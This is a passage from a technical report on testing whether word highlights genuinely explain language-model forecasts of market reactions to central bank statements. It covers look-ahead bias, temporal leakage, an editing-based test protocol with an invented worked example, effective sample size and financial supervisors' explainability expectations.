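In the resulting series, shocks towards higher rates precede lower output and inflation, much as economic theory predicts. Changes in futures prices alone do not show this pattern. The language model is a weak predictor, however. On 33 statements left out of training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with the actual changes, compared with 0.1 for predictions from the rate decision alone. With so few statements, a 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.2 runs from about −0.15 to 0.51, so the true correlation could be zero.

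Handlan compares nearly identical released statements. She does not score single words, and says the network cannot be interpreted that way. The September and October 2006 statements both described slower growth and left the policy rate unchanged, but October's added that the economy was likely to expand. The predicted change in rate expectations was 0.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher for October. Between May and June 2019, the statement became less certain about inflation, and the prediction rose by 1.3 basis points.

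These differences are in the expected direction, as is the difference for a third pair. Three pairs are too few to establish much, and the statements in the third also differ in their rate decision. The network was probably trained on most of these statements, since four-fifths of the sample went into training. Even so, a difference between two complete predictions is easier to interpret than a shaded word, because it shows how far and in which direction the output moved.

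Doh and colleagues instead used the drafts as reference points for the tone of the released statement. They analysed 103 statements from 2004 to 2016 with an encoder that turns each text into a vector of 512 numbers. The original encoder handled numbers in the text badly. For example, it rated "keep the rate at 3.75 percent" as more similar to an increase of 0.50 points than to one of 0.25. They corrected this by training an extra layer on pairs of sentences with different numbers. A forecasting model's encoder could have the same flaw, so a highlighted "0–0.25%" is weak evidence that the encoder represents the size of the rate.

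Let $\text{sim}$ be the cosine similarity of two texts, $S_t$ the statement released at meeting $t$, $A_t$ the dovish draft and $C_t$ the hawkish one. Doh and colleagues define

$$N=1-\text{sim}(S_t,S_{t-1}),\qquad T=\frac{\text{sim}(S_t,C_t)-\text{sim}(S_t,A_t)}{1-\text{sim}(A_t,C_t)}$$

where $N$ is the statement's novelty and $T$ its tone, from −1 (dovish) to 1 (hawkish). Their measure of the policy stance is $N\times T$. If the statement's similarity is 0.95 to the hawkish draft, 0.91 to the dovish draft and 0.90 to the previous statement, and the drafts have a similarity of 0.90 to each other, then $T$ is 0.04/0.10 = 0.4, $N$ is 0.1 and the stance is 0.04.

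They subtract the stance that investors expected, which they model as a mixture of the two extremes. If investors give the dovish version a probability $p$, the surprise simplifies to

$$N\,\big[T-(1-2p)\big]$$

The statement in the example is a hawkish surprise of 0.04 if $p$ = 0.5, but a dovish surprise of −0.02 if $p$ = 0.2, because investors then expected something more hawkish. A highlight based only on the words could not show this difference.

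Under this formula, when the central bank repeats its previous statement exactly, $N$ is zero and so is the surprise, even if investors had expected a change. Doh and colleagues also choose $p$ separately for each meeting to fit the surprises to bond returns, so the close fit is weak evidence for the measure. Stock returns are a more independent check. A typical surprise towards tighter policy (one standard deviation) lowered stock prices by about 0.2 to 0.4 percent.

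They then estimated how the market would have reacted to different wording:

| Meeting | Released wording | Alternative wording | Stock return after release | Estimated return with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | low rates "for an extended period" | low rates at least until mid-2012 | −0.11% | +0.39% |
| December 2016 | "only gradual increases" | "additional gradual increases" | about +0.05% | −1.10% |

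All three drafts for November 2010 kept the rate range at 0–0.25 percent, so the range cannot explain the estimated difference between them, even if a highlight shades it darkly. The estimates in the last column come from a model, and it is not clear how far they isolate the quoted phrases, because Doh and colleagues describe replacing sentences in one place and the entire statement in another. Some of the effect also comes from novelty rather than tone, about a third in 2010 and 60 percent in 2016. In a 2025 revision, they model each released statement as a mixture of a dovish and a hawkish draft.

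### Repeated wording and the press conference

Central banks reuse much of their wording, so a sentence can be important to policy but contain no news. Tang and Yang (2026), in *Mind the Shift*, criticize methods that classify each Federal Reserve statement in isolation, because market reactions also depend on how the tone has shifted since the last one. Handlan (2022) found that expectations of the policy rate moved more when a statement was less similar to the previous one. Together, this similarity and the change in the policy rate explained 1.5 times as much of the variation as the rate change alone.

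GS-Fuse takes the current announcement as input, but not the previous one, so it can learn that a phrase is common but can't detect whether the phrase has just changed. Its developers wanted to know whether the highlights avoided boilerplate, yet by 2014 the sentence about the 0–0.25 percent range was boilerplate to investors because it repeated earlier statements.

*Bargaining over Words* (Ahn, Cook and Doh, 2025) studies how members of the rate-setting committee use the wording of statements to express their views. New wording may therefore reflect a compromise between members more than a change in the outlook for rates.

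Some of the news may not be in the statement. Byun, Fees and colleagues (2026) found that the Federal Reserve's press conferences correlate more strongly with future policy than its other communications. They describe the statements as a coarse signal that the press conference refines. Handlan's 30-minute window limits the influence of such later news, but GS-Fuse's shortest forecast covers half a trading day. When a press conference follows the decision, the market's movement over that period reflects both events, but highlights of the statement cannot mark what the chair said afterwards.

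### When a model recognises the episode

A pretrained language model may contain information about what happened after an old announcement. Its "forecasts" for that period can then use information that nobody had at the time, a problem called look-ahead bias. This bias also affects attempts to measure expectations from text. Fernández-Fuertes (2025), in *Monetary Policy Shocks*, uses language models to derive expectations from documents published before each Federal Reserve meeting, and reports that the resulting surprises are less noisy than those derived from market prices. Using only earlier documents doesn't remove later information from the models' training data.

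GS-Fuse is open to the same problem. Splitting the events by date keeps the forecaster from training on later prices, but its language models learned from text written long after 2014. The phrase about ending asset purchases in October identifies the meeting almost as clearly as a date would. If the model used that phrase to recognise the meeting, deleting it would change the forecast and a highlight on it would be faithful, but the reader would still learn little about how the model handles an announcement it has never encountered.

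Forecasting models can also learn characteristics of the period their data come from. Xue, Guesmi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*, trained models on 49,799 news articles to predict whether a stock would rise or fall the next day. They compared a chronological split with random splits, in which training and test articles come from the same weeks and so share names, vocabulary and market conditions. The score in the table is the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

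| Text representation and classifier | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| FinBERT, a financial language model, kept fixed, with a linear classifier | 0.068 | 0.060 |
| FinBERT, trained further on the task | 0.174 | 0.064 |
| MiniLM, a small language model, with decision trees | 0.178 | 0.033 |

Random splits inflated scores by up to 6.5 times in the combinations Xue and colleagues tested. They warn that these ratios become unstable when the chronological score is close to zero, and the ratio for the further-trained FinBERT falls from 2.7 to 1.75 when the test sets are the same size. The pattern still suggests that much of the apparent skill came from features of the period. A highlight for such a model might mark a company's name because of how its shares moved in those months, which an analyst could mistake for the effect of the news.

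One remedy is to mask the names and dates. Kong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Narrative Semantics for Financial Volatility Forecasting*, note that this can keep a language model from using what it has memorized, but may also remove information the forecast needs. For their volatility forecasts, they instead use a series of language models with successive cut-off dates. They process each day's news with a model whose training text ends a year earlier.

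Masking can also test whether the language model recognizes announcements and recalls their outcomes. A tester can mask names and dates in announcements from before and after the model's cut-off date and compare how much the forecast error rises. If it rises by 12 percent for the earlier announcements and 2 percent for the later ones, both figures include the loss of useful information, but only the first can include the loss of memorized outcomes. The 10-point difference then suggests recognition, unless names and dates were more informative in the earlier period.

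Central bank statements are harder to anonymize than company news. With "October" removed, a statement still mentions the end of the asset purchases, which fits few other meetings. Masking that clause too would hide which meeting it was, but it would also remove the decision that the forecaster is supposed to use.

### What readers do with highlights

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether highlights help people judge a model. They divided 180 people without a background in machine learning into nine groups. Every group saw bird photographs and an image classifier's answers. Eight groups also saw explanations, with a different method for each group, and the ninth saw none.

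The participants then predicted which images the classifier would get right and which it would get wrong. Akula and Zhu counted correct predictions of its successes as justified trust and correct predictions of its failures as justified mistrust, and combined the two into a measure of reliance. Five of the methods produced heat maps of important image areas, and none of the groups shown these maps did significantly better than the group without explanations.

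Two of the other methods did better. One described the influence of concepts such as stripes, and the other showed how a picture would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. Participants rated the usefulness of these two at 7.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 9, while no heat map scored above 2.1. The heat maps also did not help people tell more reliable classifiers from less reliable ones.

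The title goes further than the experiment supports. The study tested five heat-map methods, including gradients and LIME, but not attention weights, and its pictures contained no text. With about 20 people per group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a highlight will help an analyst judge when to trust a forecast. Pruthi and colleagues misled students with disguised attention, which suggests that a highlight can even do harm by making people confident about the wrong thing.

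The method that changed the picture helped people looking at birds, which is encouraging for announcements. The equivalent would be to show analysts the forecast for the released statement next to the forecasts for alternative drafts. They could then see, for example, that a hawkish draft would have raised the predicted yield by 0.05 points. Whether this would help analysts as much needs to be tested separately.

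### Highlights as a reading aid

A highlight can be useful even if it doesn't explain a forecast. The PPI releases in GS-Fuse's data average 792 words, and someone who has to react within minutes may find it helpful to have the sectors and percentages marked, as the PPI example does well. Akula and Zhu measured how well people understood a model, not how quickly they found information, so their results don't count against this use.

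Plausibility is a reasonable standard for this purpose, and researchers can test it directly by timing readers and counting the important facts they miss. The forecasting model may be unnecessary, since a rule that marks figures and their subjects would give readers much of the same help. For central bank statements, marking the words that have changed since the previous meeting is probably even more useful. In 2014, it would have directed a reader to the new parts of the statement instead of the familiar rate range.

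Showing the highlight next to a forecast is risky because readers will naturally take the marked words as the model's reasons. A caption such as "figures and changed wording" would describe the display accurately, but "Why the model predicts a fall" would need evidence from the model itself.

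## How to test and report a highlight on an announcement forecast

A caption such as "Why the model predicts a fall" can be wrong for several unrelated reasons, so one test isn't enough to support it. It makes sense to run the easiest checks first and drop the claim as soon as a check fails.

### The order of checks

| Check | The claim stops if |
|---|---|
| Trace the score through the code | the model computes its forecast without the score |
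| Replace the whole text and keep the prices | the forecast barely moves |
| Scramble the trained layers that produce the score | the highlight barely changes |
| Edit the highlighted words, then random words of the same kind and number | the highlighted words don't move the forecast more |
| Repeat the editing with other random seeds and other periods | the advantage of the highlighted words disappears |

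Tracing matters for attention weights and alignment scores. Scores from deletion or gradients pass the tracing test automatically because they are calculated from the forecast. When a score fails, as GS-Fuse's word scores do in the published equations, a developer can still treat the marked words as a guess about what affects the forecast and test it by editing them. A good result would support a claim about those words, but not about the score.

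Testers should decide how small a change in the forecast counts as "barely" before they see any results. For a model like Aurora, which draws its forecasts at random, a larger change counts only if it also exceeds the usual difference between two runs on the same text.

The scrambling check does not test what the decoder does with the words. Only the editing check tests every step from word to forecast.

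Most of the work in the editing check is making the comparison fair. The check should compare highlighted figures with other figures and highlighted verbs with other verbs, since changing "2 percent" will usually matter more than changing "the". It also helps if the person writing the replacements doesn't know which words are highlighted.

The highlight may change when the model is retrained, but each version's own highlighted words must still have an advantage over random ones.

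### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model forecasts how far the two-year Treasury yield will move in the 30 minutes after a Federal Reserve statement, and its developer shades the words with the highest cross-attention weights. The model uses these weights to compute its forecast, and scrambling the layers that produce them changes the shading. Replacing the statement with one from another meeting changes the forecast by 4.0 basis points on average.

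The tester edits five words in each of 27 statements that the model didn't train on. For the random edits, the tester draws 20 different sets of comparable words per statement and averages the results. The tester also trains the model five times and averages over the versions.

| Words edited | Average size of the change in the forecast |
|---|---|
| Highlighted | 2.1 basis points |
| Random, comparable | 1.2 basis points |
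| Least highlighted, comparable | 0.9 basis points |

Random words account for 1.2 of the 2.1, so the highlight's own contribution is 0.9. Reporting only the 2.1 would overstate it.

To measure the uncertainty in that difference, the tester computes it separately for each statement. One statement might give 5.0 − 3.1 = 1.9 and another 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Pairing the edits this way removes variation caused by some statements being sensitive to any edit. The tester then draws 27 statements at random from the 27, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95 percent of the averages form the paired bootstrap interval. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.8, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.6 basis points.

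The advantage is positive in all five versions of the model, from 0.6 to 1.2 basis points. It is also positive in both halves of the test period, at 0.7 for the first 13 statements and 1.1 for the last 14, although the interval for the first half (−0.2 to 1.6) includes zero. The tester can therefore write: "Across 27 statements, changing the highlighted words moved the forecast by 0.9 basis points more than changing comparable words (95 percent interval 0.2 to 1.6)."

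This claim is about the highlights on average. In 8 of the 27 statements, the random edits moved the forecast more, so a reader can't assume that the shading is right for the next statement. For a single statement, it is better to report the edit itself. If changing "raises" to "holds" takes one version's forecast from +3.0 to +0.8 basis points, that change is exact for that version and needs no interval, as long as the model always gives the same forecast for the same text.

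### How many independent events there are

The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, which gives only about 136 statements from 2008, when GS-Fuse's S&P 500 prices begin, to 2024. If the latest 20 percent form the test set, it contains about 27 statements. The data for the one-month Treasury yield begin in 2013, which leaves about 96 statements and a test set of about 19.

With differences as variable as in the example, a test needs about 102 statements, or nearly 13 years of meetings, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.5 basis points. A failed editing check on 27 statements may therefore mean only that the advantage is too small to detect with so few. The tester still can't claim that the highlight is faithful, because nothing supports that claim, but the failed check doesn't show that the highlight is unfaithful.

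There are fewer than 27 independent cases, because they all date from about September 2021 onwards, when the Federal Reserve raised rates quickly, held them and then began to cut, and because neighbouring statements share much of their wording. Resampling neighbouring meetings in blocks would account for some of this dependence. The period may also be unusual. Acosta, Ajello and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Market Effects of FOMC Communication*, find that large monetary policy surprises have returned in recent years.

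GS-Fuse's dataset looks far bigger, with 16,302 articles on Federal Reserve decisions from 2002 to 2024. But Zhang and colleagues list these articles on 1,482 "event days", an average of exactly 11 per day. The average is also exactly 11 for employment reports and consumer price releases, and within 1.5 percent of 11 for the other three types of announcement.

The most likely reason is that each original text comes with ten machine-written rewrites. GS-Fuse takes its announcements from the CAMEF dataset, where Zhang and colleagues list 255 Federal Reserve documents and 2,550 rewrites. This is an inference, because the GS-Fuse paper never mentions the rewrites. It does mention adding news articles that are similar enough to each type of announcement, but a similarity cut-off is unlikely to keep exactly ten for every original.

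The 1,482 originals also cannot all be decisions, because there were only about 184 scheduled meetings in those 23 years. Most are probably the added news articles. The six announcement types together have 12,267 event days, but the period had only about 5,800 trading days, so many of the texts must share the same prices.

The effective sample depends on how similar the results are for texts about the same event. If $n$ texts come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

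$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent texts. With groups of 11 and a correlation of 0.8, the 16,302 articles are worth about 1,811. With a correlation of 1 they are worth 1,482, and if only the meetings are independent, about 184. In that last case, an interval that treated every article as independent would be more than nine times too narrow.

The same mistake would make the interval in the worked example too narrow. Adding ten rewrites of each of the 27 statements gives 297 texts. If the rewrites behaved like their originals, the interval would shrink from 0.2–1.6 to 0.7–1.1, even though no meetings had been added. Resampling whole meetings, with all the texts about each meeting kept together, avoids this problem.

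Rewrites could also harm training. A rewrite that turns a rate increase into a cut describes an event that never happened, so the prices that followed the real statement are the wrong outcome for it. A model trained on eleven conflicting versions with the same outcome would learn to ignore the facts in the text. CAMEF avoids this problem by using its rewrites only as wrong answers. It is unclear whether GS-Fuse also avoids it. Its developers could settle this by publishing an event label for every text and saying which texts they used for training and testing.

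Testing on announcements that are released more often would ease the shortage. A fifth of CAMEF's reports on unemployment claims, for example, would make a test set of about 183. But those reports consist largely of figures, and a highlight that works on them may not work on a central bank's carefully negotiated prose.

### Wording that matches the evidence

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
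| A score from a side branch | "The alignment module scores these words highly." |
| An attention weight that enters the forecast | "The model gives these words the most attention weight in its cross-attention layer." |
| The same, and replacing the text moves the forecast | "The forecast depends on the statement. Shading shows attention weights." |
| The same, and scrambling changes the highlight | "The shading reflects what the attention layer learned in training." |
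| An edit to one statement | "Changing 'raises' to 'holds' lowers this forecast by 2.2 basis points." |
| Edits to many statements, with controls, seeds and periods | "Changing the highlighted words moves forecasts by 0.9 basis points more than changing comparable words (95 percent interval 0.2 to 1.6, 27 meetings)." |

By this standard, some of the wording about GS-Fuse is too strong. Zhang and colleagues conclude from one Federal Reserve text that the model "consistently attends to the policy instrument and its numerical setting". One text can't show consistency, and "attends" suggests that the scores play a part in the forecast. The case supports a claim closer to "In this text, the alignment module scores the policy rate and its range highly."

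None of these checks supports the claim "These words moved yields", because they all test the model, not the market. Supporting it requires price data from a window in which little else happened. The San Francisco Fed's *U.S. Monetary Policy Event-Study Database* has 30-minute windows around statements and separate 70-minute windows for press conferences. Separate windows matter because Acosta and colleagues find that press conferences affect most asset prices more strongly than statements do. They recommend combining the two to measure the total policy surprise, but a model that uses only the statement as input should be judged on the statement's window. Price changes in that window still reflect the whole statement, so crediting particular words would take a further comparison, such as one with the alternative drafts.

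A report should also state which layer and heads the shading comes from, how many words it marks, what replaced them, and how many separate meetings the test covers, so that others can repeat the test. It should include failed checks too. Otherwise a developer could try twenty combinations of layers and heads and publish only the one that happened to pass.

### What financial supervisors ask of explanations

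A researcher can publish a loosely worded highlight without much consequence, but a bank that uses the forecast may have to justify it to a supervisor. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives its authors' own views, reviewed what supervisors expect. Only a few national authorities had specific guidelines on managing model risk, and many of those guidelines didn't mention explainability by name. They implied it by requiring banks to document a model's logic and limitations, have independent staff validate the model, and understand it well enough to challenge its results.

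Some of these expectations closely resemble the checks above. US agencies define explainability as how an AI approach "uses inputs to produce outputs", and plausible shading doesn't show how the output depends on the input. cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system* notes that the Swiss supervisor FINMA made explainability a key point for banks in guidance from December 2024. When a firm must justify decisions to clients, investors or auditors, FINMA looks at what drives the model and how it behaves under different conditions. Replacing the text and editing words would provide direct evidence of both.

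A bank that buys its forecasting model may be unable to trace the score, because the vendor won't share the code. In that case, the US guidelines let the bank rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Editing words is a form of sensitivity analysis and only requires running the model. The United Arab Emirates' guidelines are stricter and treat a purchased model as unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it.

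Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that explanations can misrepresent a model's decision, change drastically after a small change in the input, or mislead while looking plausible. They also note that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. They suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods for a complex model, with stricter standards for riskier uses. An illustration in a research note would need much less support than a forecast that helps to set a bank's capital.

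They would also let banks use some models that fall slightly short of the explainability standard, provided the models clearly outperform simpler ones and the banks add safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic shut-offs. The obvious comparison for an announcement model is a simpler model that uses only prices. If adding the text reduces the error by only a few percent, a bank might struggle to justify using a model it can't fully explain.

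Supervisors have kept working on the subject since that paper appeared. GFMA (2025), a financial industry association's newsletter, reports that the association's Asian affiliate responded in October 2025 to a discussion paper on AI from Malaysia's central bank. A bank should therefore check its supervisor's current rules before deciding how much testing a highlight needs.
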